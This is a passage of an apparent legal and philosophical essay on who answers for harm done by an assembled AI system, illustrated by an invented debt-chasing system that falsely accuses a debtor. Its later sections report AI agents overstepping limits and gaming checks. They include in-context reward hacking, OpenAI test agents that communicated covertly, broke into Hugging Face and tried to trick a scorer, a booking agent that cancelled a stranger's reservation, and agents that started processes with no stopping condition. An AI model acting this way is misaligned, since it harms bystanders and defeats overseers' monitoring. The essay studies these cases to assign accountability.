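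It exempts tools, services and components that the supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. This is reasonable, since a volunteer who publishes code cannot sign a contract with everyone who downloads it. But the code that joins the parts of an assembled system is often open source, so the exemption may cover the people who best understand how the parts connect.

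The Omnibus also made breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### The invoice system under the Act

The wholesaler is a deployer because it uses AI in its business. It is probably a provider too. The Act's definition includes a business that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use, and the letters went out under the wholesaler's name.

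The wholesaler could reply that its staff developed nothing and only connected finished products. It could add that the Act defines putting into service in terms of a system's intended purpose, and nobody at the wholesaler wrote one down. But the prompt asking for "the message most likely to get this invoice paid" comes close to a written purpose.

The answer makes little practical difference, because the use is almost certainly not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues classify agents that process invoices as high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness. The wholesaler's system chased an existing debt and did not decide who should receive credit. Also, the debtor is a company, and the Act's credit category covers only natural persons.

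The wholesaler therefore had to support its staff's understanding of AI, and perhaps make sure the messages' recipients knew they were dealing with an AI system. The Act did not require anyone to read the letters, restrict the connector or consider what the parts might do together.

The scheduler's maker has no duties under the Act, because its product is not AI and the whole system is not high-risk. If the wholesaler added credit scoring, the maker would need a written agreement from December 2027, though it might not know that its tool was part of a high-risk system. The maker would have little to disclose except that a job repeats until someone cancels it, but that would help anyone assessing the risk of a system that writes to people who do not reply.

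Even if a breach were clear, the debtor would gain little, because any fine would go to the state. If the wholesaler had a turnover of €2 million, it could be fined at most €60,000 for breaching a high-risk duty.

### Singapore's division of responsibilities

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework does not depend on a list of high-risk uses, so it would cover a system that chases debts even if that system never assessed anyone's credit.

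The framework keeps people accountable for what agents do and divides the work among them. Leaders decide which uses to allow and what limits to set. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and security staff protect it. Users need training to use it responsibly. The organisation should also agree with outside model developers and tool suppliers on who is responsible for what, usually through contracts.

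It recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data before launch, restricting the agent to approved services, and requiring human approval at important points. These precautions would have helped the debtor far more than the EU rules. If the wholesaler had required approval before the system wrote to anyone new, an employee would have seen the letter to the debtor's clients before it went out.

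But nobody can fine a business for ignoring voluntary guidance. The wholesaler also never decided to deploy an agent, so it would have had little reason to look for advice about one.

### The downstream principle

Another approach is to assign a duty at each point where one part of the system hands something to another. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, bases this on promise theory, which he helped develop about twenty years ago to describe cooperation between independent pieces of software. An agent in this theory can be a person, a program or almost anything else that acts independently. No agent can promise anything on another's behalf. A supplier can offer something, but only the receiver can decide whether to take it.

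Burgess compares passing an input to another party to throwing a ball. The catcher can let the ball drop, although people tend to think the thrower determines whether someone catches it. His downstream principle therefore makes the party that accepts an input responsible for accepting it and for its own actions afterward.

In the invoice system, the model accepted the prompt and is responsible for its reply. The scaffold accepted the false accusation and passed it to the connector. It did not have to, so Burgess would hold it responsible "no matter how inappropriate" the model's reply was. The connector made no independent choices, so its role was to keep to its access settings and work as advertised. Burgess holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it, and the owner here is the wholesaler.

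The principle suggests a simple duty to check what you receive before you act on it. It also shows why not reading the letters is no excuse. The wholesaler connected the model to live email without a check, and so in effect agreed in advance to send whatever the model wrote.

The principle works less well when the receiver cannot judge what it is accepting. Burgess would make an agent responsible for rejecting a tool's false results, which is fair if the results are absurd but not if they look ordinary. The accountability horizon is a problem here because a business deciding whether to accept something often cannot see how its supplier produced it.

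Acceptance may also mean very little. Burgess concedes that people often agree to terms and conditions "with only half a thought" and usually have little ability to refuse. He still treats them as responsible for safe use once they agree, except where there are serious bugs.

It is also unclear where the chain should end. The debtor's clients were downstream of the letter and chose to believe it and leave. Taken literally, the principle would make them partly responsible for the debtor's loss. The debtor accepted nothing and so has no place in the chain. Burgess says the agent must clean up any mess involving third parties. That is sensible, but it does not follow from a rule about acceptance.

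He admits that tracing responsibility through a complicated system will usually end in a compromise, because a decision may not be traceable to any particular person. He suggests that society might eventually treat advanced agents like minors, and later as responsible individuals. That would not help a debtor unless the agent had money.

### When everyone complies and nobody checks the whole

The main objection to setting duties for each link is that every business could meet its own while nobody examined the combination. Even if the developer documented its model accurately, the tool suppliers described their products, and the wholesaler trained its staff, the letter might still go out.

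Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed this problem. They write that existing duties attach to particular roles and sectors, which do not match an agent's work from start to finish. A supervisor may see only the final message, although the mistake happened several steps earlier in another company's tool, and that company may also hold the logs.

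European supervision has a similar gap. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. The wholesaler built its system on an unrelated company's model, so a national authority would supervise the system and the Commission would supervise the model. The two authorities have to cooperate, but neither would supervise both the system and the model.

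Supporters can reply that the law should make someone responsible for examining the whole system. The Act already does this for high-risk systems. The provider must assess the complete system, and the written agreements are meant to give it the information it needs. Nannini and colleagues think the provider should begin by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it could affect. For the invoice system, this might take an hour, and the list would show that the agent can email anyone.

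Jenkins and colleagues similarly recommend analysing cause and effect across the whole system before anyone approves it, including how a failure in one part could cause others to fail. This answers the objection well when one business controls the assembly. The invoice system is exempt only because the Act limits the duty to high-risk uses, and a legislature could require at least a short inventory for any system that contacts strangers without supervision.

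Deciding when the examination should happen is harder. The invoice system had no launch day, and an inventory taken before someone added the connector would have listed only a program that drafted letters for staff to read. The duty would therefore have to apply again whenever someone connected a new tool. Jenkins and colleagues leave the question of how oversight should change at that point for further research.

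If a system chooses its own tools while running, no person is present when it connects to them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. For a system that is not high-risk, the most practical duty is probably to restrict it to approved tools and recipients, as Singapore recommends. But the assembler would have to set those limits before knowing which tools the system will need, and each tool left off the list makes the system less useful.

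## The view that no one in the chain is at fault

If every business in the chain carried out its duties and the letter still went out, some philosophers think nobody would deserve blame, because nobody had enough knowledge or control. Victims like the debtor could still be compensated. Several writers who take the idea seriously suggest measures such as a compensation fund, compulsory insurance, or a legal status that would let the system itself owe the money.

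### The responsibility gap

The argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the ordinary view that blame requires knowledge and control. With most machines, the manual determines who had that control, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. If someone burns down a house with a candle that works normally, that person is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

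Sometimes nobody is at fault. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole and is lost. Few people would blame the technician. Society absorbs losses of this kind, partly through taxes and insurance.

Matthias thinks such cases will multiply as machines keep learning after they leave the factory. One of his examples is a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes to improve. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling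 such lifts without proper warnings. That is a large concession, since a seller can warn customers that a machine is unpredictable without predicting any particular failure.

The invoice system fits the argument only in part. Nobody at the wholesaler foresaw the letter, but Matthias relies on cases in which supervision is impossible or too expensive, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. The wholesaler's staff used to read every letter and could have continued. Matthias also separates neural networks, whose stored knowledge nobody can read directly, from older programs, whose stored facts anyone can inspect and correct. The invoice system stored information in both ways, since the model's parameters were unreadable but the notes file was plain text and recorded a month of failed reminders to one debtor.

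### Why sceptics deny the gap

Critics reply that somebody always decided to release or run the machine, and that anyone who did so knowing it was unpredictable took that risk. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that responsibility gaps can arise but denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators.

Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no such gap exists, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new technology. The wholesaler could still owe the debtor an explanation and owe the debtor's clients a correction, even if no employee deserved blame.

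Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, similarly treat the development and use of AI as a cooperative process in which participants share responsibilities. If they are right, the debtor has too many possible defendants, and joint liability is a better remedy than a fund.

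In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, and handing the decision to a machine can spare them the burden of choosing. A hospital with one ventilator and two dying patients might be such a case. But the wholesaler faced no such dilemma, since it could have stopped writing.

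### When nobody chose the combination

The sceptics' reply works best for a single machine that somebody switched on. In the invoice system, staff made a series of reasonable choices, but nobody chose the system that resulted from them.

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, states the difficulty in logical terms. Suppose Alice intends one act, *a*, while Bob intends another, *b*, and the two acts jointly produce a result, *C*. It does not follow that either of them intended that result:

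¬[(Alice means *a* ∧ Bob means *b* ∧ (*a* ∧ *b* cause *C*)) → Alice and Bob mean *C*]

Anyone who judges only intentions will therefore find two harmless acts and nobody to hold responsible for *C*.

However, people are to blame for carelessness as well as for intended harm. List borrows the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. Such a gap exists if something too simple to bear responsibility does an act, nobody else is fully responsible for that act, and a normal human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A clerk who knowingly sent the false accusation would certainly have been responsible, and the invoice system is probably too simple to be, so the dispute is about whether anybody else was fully responsible.

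Sceptics can point out that for weeks nobody at the wholesaler looked at what the parts were doing together. That was a serious omission, but it is hard to blame one person for it, because nobody had the job of looking.

### Faultless responsibility

Floridi proposes assigning responsibility without looking for a guilty person. If an outcome is bad, he holds everyone whose actions helped to cause it fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. This network of contributors then changes its behaviour, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable.

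He takes the idea from the training of neural networks, in which a program works backwards from an error and adjusts the connections that produced it. He also borrows from strict liability, but his proposal concerns moral responsibility, so it would not by itself give the debtor a right to money.

The default has exceptions, which Floridi illustrates with two Dutch cases. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side. In 1948 the country's Supreme Court held that when a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily fix the problem. In 1931, when a fourth boat moored beside three others where the limit was three, the same court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

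The wholesaler's staff were much like the cyclists, because any staff member could have paused the scheduler or asked who was reading the letters. The tool suppliers were more like the three moored boats, because they helped to cause the harm but could not easily have prevented it. The suppliers would probably be excused under Floridi's approach.

One objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor foresaw. Floridi accepts that this is sometimes tragic. His main answer is that everyone should know the rule in advance, so that they restrain one another. Cyclists can see a third rider coming, but the wholesaler's suppliers could not see one another, and staff who thought they were improving a drafting tool had no reason to think the rule applied to them. Floridi also admits that the rule could make careful people too cautious while reckless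 people rely on their restraint.

### Is the system or the company an agent?

Another way to fill the gap is to hold a group or a machine responsible in its own right. List argues that organised groups such as companies and states can be agents distinct from their members. He suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. The invoice system arguably qualifies, with its notes, prompt and connector filling these three roles. Many cooperating groups do not qualify as agents themselves. When workers strike together, for example, List thinks the agents are still the individual workers.

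Being an agent is not enough for responsibility, as a cat can pursue a mouse without being morally to blame. List adds three conditions:

- the agent can judge what is right and wrong, and respond to that judgement
- it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it
- it has control over which option it takes

The invoice system probably fails the first condition. If someone had asked, the model might well have answered that false accusations are wrong, but the assembled system had no step that posed the question or withheld a letter based on the answer. Many companies have ethics committees or compliance staff to make such checks, and List counts these procedures as evidence that a company can be a moral agent.

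The wholesaler is a more promising candidate for blame than its software. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks that blaming the company itself might have closed that gap in responsibility. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler could be at fault for letting a system write to strangers with nobody in charge, even if each employee had a good excuse. Blaming the wholesaler is probably the best answer to the claim that no one was at fault, and it doesn't require treating software as a person.

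List would let businesses use autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on all of it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability is plausible only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. List's rule probably would not have applied to the wholesaler, because few regulators would consider overdue invoices a high-stakes setting.

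### Three liability regimes

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, reject the idea that one liability rule can fit every AI system. They propose three.

| Situation | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A person or business delegates a task to a program that makes its own decisions | A broker's trading computer loses a client more than $20 million in a day | The user alone |
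| People and software work so closely that nobody can separate their decisions | Journalists and document-sorting software wrongly accuse a company | Usually the software's producer first, which can recover shares from the others |
| Many programs react to one another without human involvement | Trading programs deepen a stock market crash | A fund that the industry pays for |

The fund applies only if neither of the other regimes does. It would probably not pay the debtor, because the scheduler and connector made no decisions of their own and only one program chose what to write. Beckers and Teubner would more likely treat the wholesaler as a user that had delegated a task, and make it pay. Unlike many strict liability rules, theirs would cover purely financial loss. Its weak point here is that nobody at the wholesaler decided to delegate debt collection, so a court would have to treat several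 small additions as one act of delegation.

The fund would be more relevant if the debtor's clients had used software purchasing agents. Suppose one agent read the letter and cancelled a contract, and other companies' agents noticed and cancelled theirs. The losses would then come from programs reacting to one another, and it would be harder to justify blaming the wholesaler for every loss.

### How a fund or compulsory insurance would pay

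Under Beckers and Teubner's plan, companies would pay into the fund in advance according to their market share. For stock market crashes, the money would come from a small access fee on the makers and users of trading programs. A regulator would run the fund and decide claims.

To claim, the victim would have to show both a loss and that the interconnected programs had together broken a legal duty, so an investor could not claim for an ordinary fall in prices. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes a fund for cases in which existing liability law cannot assign responsibility. That condition suits a blameless chain better, but the debtor might have to lose several lawsuits before it could prove that nobody was liable.

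Under compulsory insurance, each operator buys a policy and its insurer pays when the operator is liable, as with cars in many countries. This requires a liability rule, and List suggests strict liability for systems that cannot bear responsibility themselves. Unlike a car owner, though, the wholesaler would not have thought to buy insurance, because it did not know that it was running anything like an agent. A fund could avoid this problem by charging model developers, who would pass the cost on in the price of every model they sell.

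Both schemes can weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose reading the letters would cost the wholesaler €1,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a €500,000 loss from 1% to 0.1%. The expected saving is €4,500 a year (0.009 × €500,000), so a wholesaler that bore its own losses should read them. If 10,000 businesses shared the fund's costs equally, its share of that saving would be 45 cents.

Making the wholesaler pay the first part of any loss would help, but that part would have to exceed about €111,000 before reading the letters became worthwhile, and a small business might not have that much. Insurers could instead charge more to customers whose systems write to strangers unsupervised, and a fund could recover payments from businesses that had been careless. Either method requires someone to judge how careful the business was, which brings back some of the inquiry into fault that the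 schemes were supposed to avoid.

Beckers and Teubner rely partly on a regulator that could order the companies best able to fix a problem to slow down their programs, build barriers between them or shut off a dangerous system. That might work for a few large trading firms, but a regulator is unlikely to discover a small wholesaler's connector before it does harm.

### Making the system a legal person

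If the law made the invoice system a legal person, it could own assets, hold insurance and be sued. The debtor could then claim against it without proving that any human was at fault. Companies already have this status. A university or a bank has legal rights because those rights help it do useful work. List would apply the same test to AI, granting legal personhood only where it served people and other beings whose interests matter in themselves. He suspects that it does not yet.

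In 2017, a European Parliament report asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Critics replied that manufacturers wanted to escape responsibility for their machines. In response, List argues that a company's legal personhood does not excuse its directors for their own actions, and that the same could hold for AI. But limited liability generally protects shareholders from a company's debts, and an AI person with little money could protect its owners in the same way.

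The invoice system had no money, so the law would have to make somebody fund it, and the debtor would then be relying on what amounts to compulsory insurance. It is also unclear what the legal person would consist of, or whether it would survive if the wholesaler replaced the scheduler. Nobody would have registered it, because nobody knew it existed. Beckers and Teubner add that when many programs interact, making each one a legal person would leave the victim searching for the responsible one. They would give a program that acts for a user a limited legal status, so that its errors count against the user but it does not become liable in the user's place.

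The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill states that an AI model is not a legal person and keeps responsibility with the companies behind it. Pope Leo XIV similarly warned, in a speech to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, that legal personhood or rights for AI could obscure human responsibility. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* covers the speech, and AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports him saying that the humans who develop AI agents should clearly bear responsibility for what those agents do.

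The warning is persuasive for the invoice system, because if the software were a legal person, the wholesaler could say that the debtor should sue the software and accept whatever it owned as compensation. But denying software personhood leaves open which humans should be held accountable. The Pope named the people who develop agents, but in this case the developer trained only the model, and the wholesaler's staff built the agent without realising it.

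## Whether goals arise without a designer, and whether anyone could foresee it

The wholesaler's staff and their accidental debt collector are invented. If real software never comes to pursue an outcome in this way, the argument that nobody is at fault is much less interesting. If it does, and people have published warnings about it, a business that ignores the risk starts to look careless, and so does a developer that fails to warn its customers. Who should pay therefore depends on evidence about how such systems behave.

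### Capabilities and goals that only the whole system has

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of termites to distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. An emergent capability is something a group can do that none of its members can do alone, such as a termite colony building a mound. A group has an emergent goal if attributing the goal to the group helps to predict its behaviour, even though attributing it to any one member would not. For example, assuming that a colony wants to build a mound predicts its behaviour well, but the same assumption about a single termite predicts that termite's behaviour badly.

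There is good evidence for emergent capabilities. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and others, who divided malicious programming tasks between a powerful model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Each model alone wrote vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they did so 43% of the time. The goal came from the person dividing up the work, though, so it would be easy to say who was to blame.

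There was much less evidence for emergent goals. Hammond and colleagues' main example is hypothetical. A set of moderation bots, each programmed to increase engagement or filter out unwelcome posts, might together shift the political views of a whole social network. They describe the subject as speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent. They did know of simple robots, modelled on termites, that build structures without central coordination, but engineers had given the robots that goal.

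### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the idea of an emergent goal into a test. An investigator makes two models of the same system. The detailed model contains every part, while the simple model replaces a group of parts with one agent that has a goal. The investigator then changes something in the detailed model, makes the matching change in the simple one, and compares the results. The group counts as one agent if the simple model keeps giving the right answer. In slightly simplified notation:

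P(τ(V); M, y) = P(V\*; M\*, ω(y))

M is the detailed model and M\* is the simple one, V and V\* are their variables, and y is the change. The function τ translates detailed outcomes into the terms of the simple model, and ω does the same for changes. The two sides are probability distributions that must match for every change under consideration, including no change at all. This makes the test fairly demanding, because many groups stop looking purposeful once somebody interferes with them.

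Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of the actor-critic design, which is common in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Training pushes the critic towards accurate predictions and the actor towards high ratings, so neither part aims at the reward itself. They prove that, in a one-step version, the pair can nevertheless be validly simplified to a single agent that maximises the reward. A combination can therefore have a goal that none of its parts has, although engineers chose this combination for that purpose.

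They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared this model's error with that of a baseline that predicted no change. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, the single-agent model's error was 95.0% lower than the baseline's. It was 88.6% lower when the median vote decided, but 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

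In the simulation, the rule for combining the votes accounted for most of the difference in results. Whether an assembled system is an agent at all may similarly depend on how the assembler connects its parts. The simulation is only suggestive evidence, because it was deliberately simple and contained no language models.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot be an agent in any interesting sense if each part follows the same rule regardless of the rules the other parts follow. The 2011 pricing programs seem to fit this description, since neither would have changed its multiplier if the other's had changed.

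The invoice system is harder to classify. The model's parameters never changed, which suggests a fixed rule. But if the notes file is part of the rule the system follows each morning, the rule changed each time the debtor ignored another letter. Whoever models the system must decide whether to count the file as part of the rule, and experts for the debtor and the wholesaler could reasonably decide differently.

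### Doubts about whether language models have stable goals

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that even a purpose-built language-model agent is an agent in the normal sense. They argue that an observer must be able to distinguish an agent from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent over time, both within a task and across runs. Its actions and descriptions should also be reasonably consistent. Language models make these conditions hard to meet because they keep no record between calls, can answer the same prompt differently, are highly sensitive to small changes in wording, and interact with the world only through text.

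Adding a memory file helps, but Perrier and Bennett do not think it solves the problem, because the file is just more text in the prompt and the model can still produce text that contradicts it. They also consider the objection that none of this matters if the system works. They accept that the consequences may be limited in some uses, but think they could be large in complex, high-stakes tasks.

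This is a good reason not to put such an agent in charge of a hospital, but a weaker reason to deny that the invoice system had a goal, because the saved prompt and the scheduler provided the continuity that the model lacks.

Their doubts matter more for foreseeability. If a small difference in the notes can turn a polite reminder into an accusation, nobody can predict when or whether it will happen. Hammond and colleagues mention a 2023 demonstration in which Fort connected an image-reading model and an image-generating model in a loop. The outputs could be stable or unstable, depending on the first input. An assembler who tried the loop once and saw nothing wrong would have learned little about how it would behave with other inputs.

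### What happens when a model sees its own results

Several experiments have tested models that receive feedback on their own actions. In 2024, Pan and colleagues gave a language model the results of its social media posts. Over time, its posts attracted more engagement but also became more harmful. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its feedback without being retrained.

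The problem has persisted in newer models. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code-writing models, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models faulty test cases, which the models could not alter, and let them revise their programs in response. Even the latest models were sensitive to the incorrect feedback and showed considerable reward hacking. Adding faulty examples to the training data reduced some of this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

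The wholesaler's notes file is a simple feedback loop of this kind. It recorded whether each letter led to payment, but not whether the letter was true or went to the right person. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that checking only the final result leaves the steps in between unconstrained, so agents can find bad shortcuts.

In these experiments, a person still chose the objective and built the loop. The model found new and worse ways to pursue that objective but did not invent one of its own. That may be enough for liability, because the invoice system also began with a goal that an employee typed, and the debtor's complaint is about how the system pursued it.

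### Two weeks with deployed agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents in conditions closer to normal use than coding tests or simulated posts. They used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging services. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with access to email and the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, and the paper presents eleven case studies of failures.

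One case study grew out of a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop, in four ways:

- They asked an agent to watch its files until nothing changed. It stopped sensibly after about three minutes.
- They asked it to keep updating a file and checking whether the file was current. It started two background programs that had no condition for stopping, and announced that the setup was complete.
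- They asked two agents to compare notes. One took its own messages for those of a twin, but recovered within about six minutes.
- They told two agents to answer each other's messages and ask follow-up questions. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

The nine-day conversation is less alarming than it sounds. It averaged about 6,700 tokens a day, so it was slow and probably cheap. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which Shapira and colleagues describe as a new goal. But the researchers had opened the conversation with a question about coordination, so the subject was unsurprising.

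The background programs are more relevant to the wholesaler. Somebody made a routine request, and the agent turned it into a permanent process on its owner's server. In another case study with a similar result, a researcher who did not own the agents asked them to remember every conversation, and their memory files grew with each exchange. She then overloaded the email server by sending ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. Neither agent warned its owner about the growing burden.

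The study also contains evidence that agents do not readily develop purposes of their own. The agents rarely used the scheduler to pursue a task unless a person told them to, and usually asked for more instructions instead. Faults in the scheduling software may have contributed, but the researchers saw no change after repairing it. In these agents, at least, persistence came mostly from people's instructions and from ordinary software that ran them repeatedly.

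### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, a much larger group of agents did develop a project that nobody had given them. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

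Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

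The best evidence so far for an emergent goal is that some agents ran experiments to get information that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own results. Nobody could have predicted this from the tasks OpenAI had set them, but it makes sense if the group was pursuing a shared project. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the main attack quickly took part.

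However, the group was not entirely coherent. OpenAI reports that agents interfered with one another's work and some refused to join because they recognised the attack as unethical. The shared project was also close to many agents' individual goal of passing.

Nobody designed the collective project, but OpenAI's training choices probably made it more likely. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded complicated cheating, and it believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company has not published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how far its wording encouraged them.

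OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they had been using as the message board, which was meant for storing software packages. Security staff rebuilt the service, which erased the board, but the leaders of that response did not know what the agents had been doing there. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had created another board.

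OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it happened. The company had not applied its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning to this test. It now believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### An agent that wanted a place in a gym class

The Australian gym-booking case is smaller and closer to the invoice system. A man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The assistant discovered that customers could cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger. It could not put the stranger back when he asked.

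The parts came from different places. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security organisation, identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude and the platform as OpenClaw, the program that Shapira and colleagues had tested. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the gym's own booking software lacked adequate checks on who could do what.

The user chose an ordinary goal but not the method, and the person who lost out had no connection with any of the software suppliers. The wholesaler's debtor was in much the same position, with more money at stake. The main difference is that the gym customer knew he was using an agent.

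### How closely real cases match the invoice system

We can usefully sort these cases by whether anyone built or offered a part as an agent, and by whether one company controlled all the parts.

| Case | Was any part an agent by design? | Did one company control all the parts? | Did the system change its methods to reach an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Yes | Yes, apart from the outside systems under attack | Yes |
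| Gym booking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nine-day conversation in *Agents of Chaos* | Yes | No | Not clearly |
| 2011 pricing programs | No | No | No |
| Invoice system (invented) | No | No | Yes |

None of the real cases matches the invoice system. Only the pricing programs lacked a purpose-built agent, and they never changed their methods. The PocketOS deletion doesn't match either, because it involved a coding agent. The invoice system is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from what models do in other settings, not an example of a documented pattern.

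Such systems could be common and still go unreported. A business that connected a few office tools would have no particular reason to report a bad letter as an AI incident, and might just apologise and disconnect the tools. But cases would also be missing if accidental assemblies seldom did anything worse than repeat themselves. Published incidents aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because agents in the news are investigated far more than spreadsheets and schedulers.

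The control column matters as much for accountability as the agent column. OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and operated the monitoring, so the Hugging Face incident raises few questions about which company in a chain should be held accountable, while the gym case raises nearly all of them. Unfortunately, the best evidence for a collective goal comes from the Hugging Face incident, where responsibility is easiest to assign.

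### What the law means by foreseeable

In negligence, a defendant generally has to pay only for harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen. It is usually enough that the person could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if not the exact course of events.

In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because, although nobody could have expected the explosion, it was obvious that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned.

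In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set the oil alight. The Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia, held that the ship's operator did not have to pay for fire damage to a wharf. A reasonable person would have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but, on the evidence at trial, would not have expected it to burn on water.

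American courts often reach similar results by asking whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct careless. Under either approach, the outcome depends largely on how broadly the court describes the harm. The debtor's lawyer would argue that the wholesaler should have foreseen a damaging letter from a system that wrote to outsiders without supervision. The wholesaler would argue that nobody could have foreseen a false accusation of fraud to the debtor's clients.

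The broader description seems more persuasive. Writing about debts ordinarily carries the risk that a letter will be wrong about someone's honesty or go to someone who should not see it. The web search and the choice of clients look more like the manhole explosion, where an expected kind of harm happened in an unexpected way. But *Wagon Mound* shows that courts can define the kind of harm more narrowly. A judge who saw an invented accusation as different in kind from a mistaken reminder could reject the claim.

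The Privy Council considered the same fire again in 1966, in a suit by the owners of two damaged ships. The owners brought different evidence about what the leaking ship's chief engineer should have known, and they won. The court accepted that the risk of fire was small, but held that a reasonable person would not have ignored it when the leak was so easy to stop. The same harm can therefore be foreseeable or not, depending on what the defendant knew.

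### Foreseeable to whom

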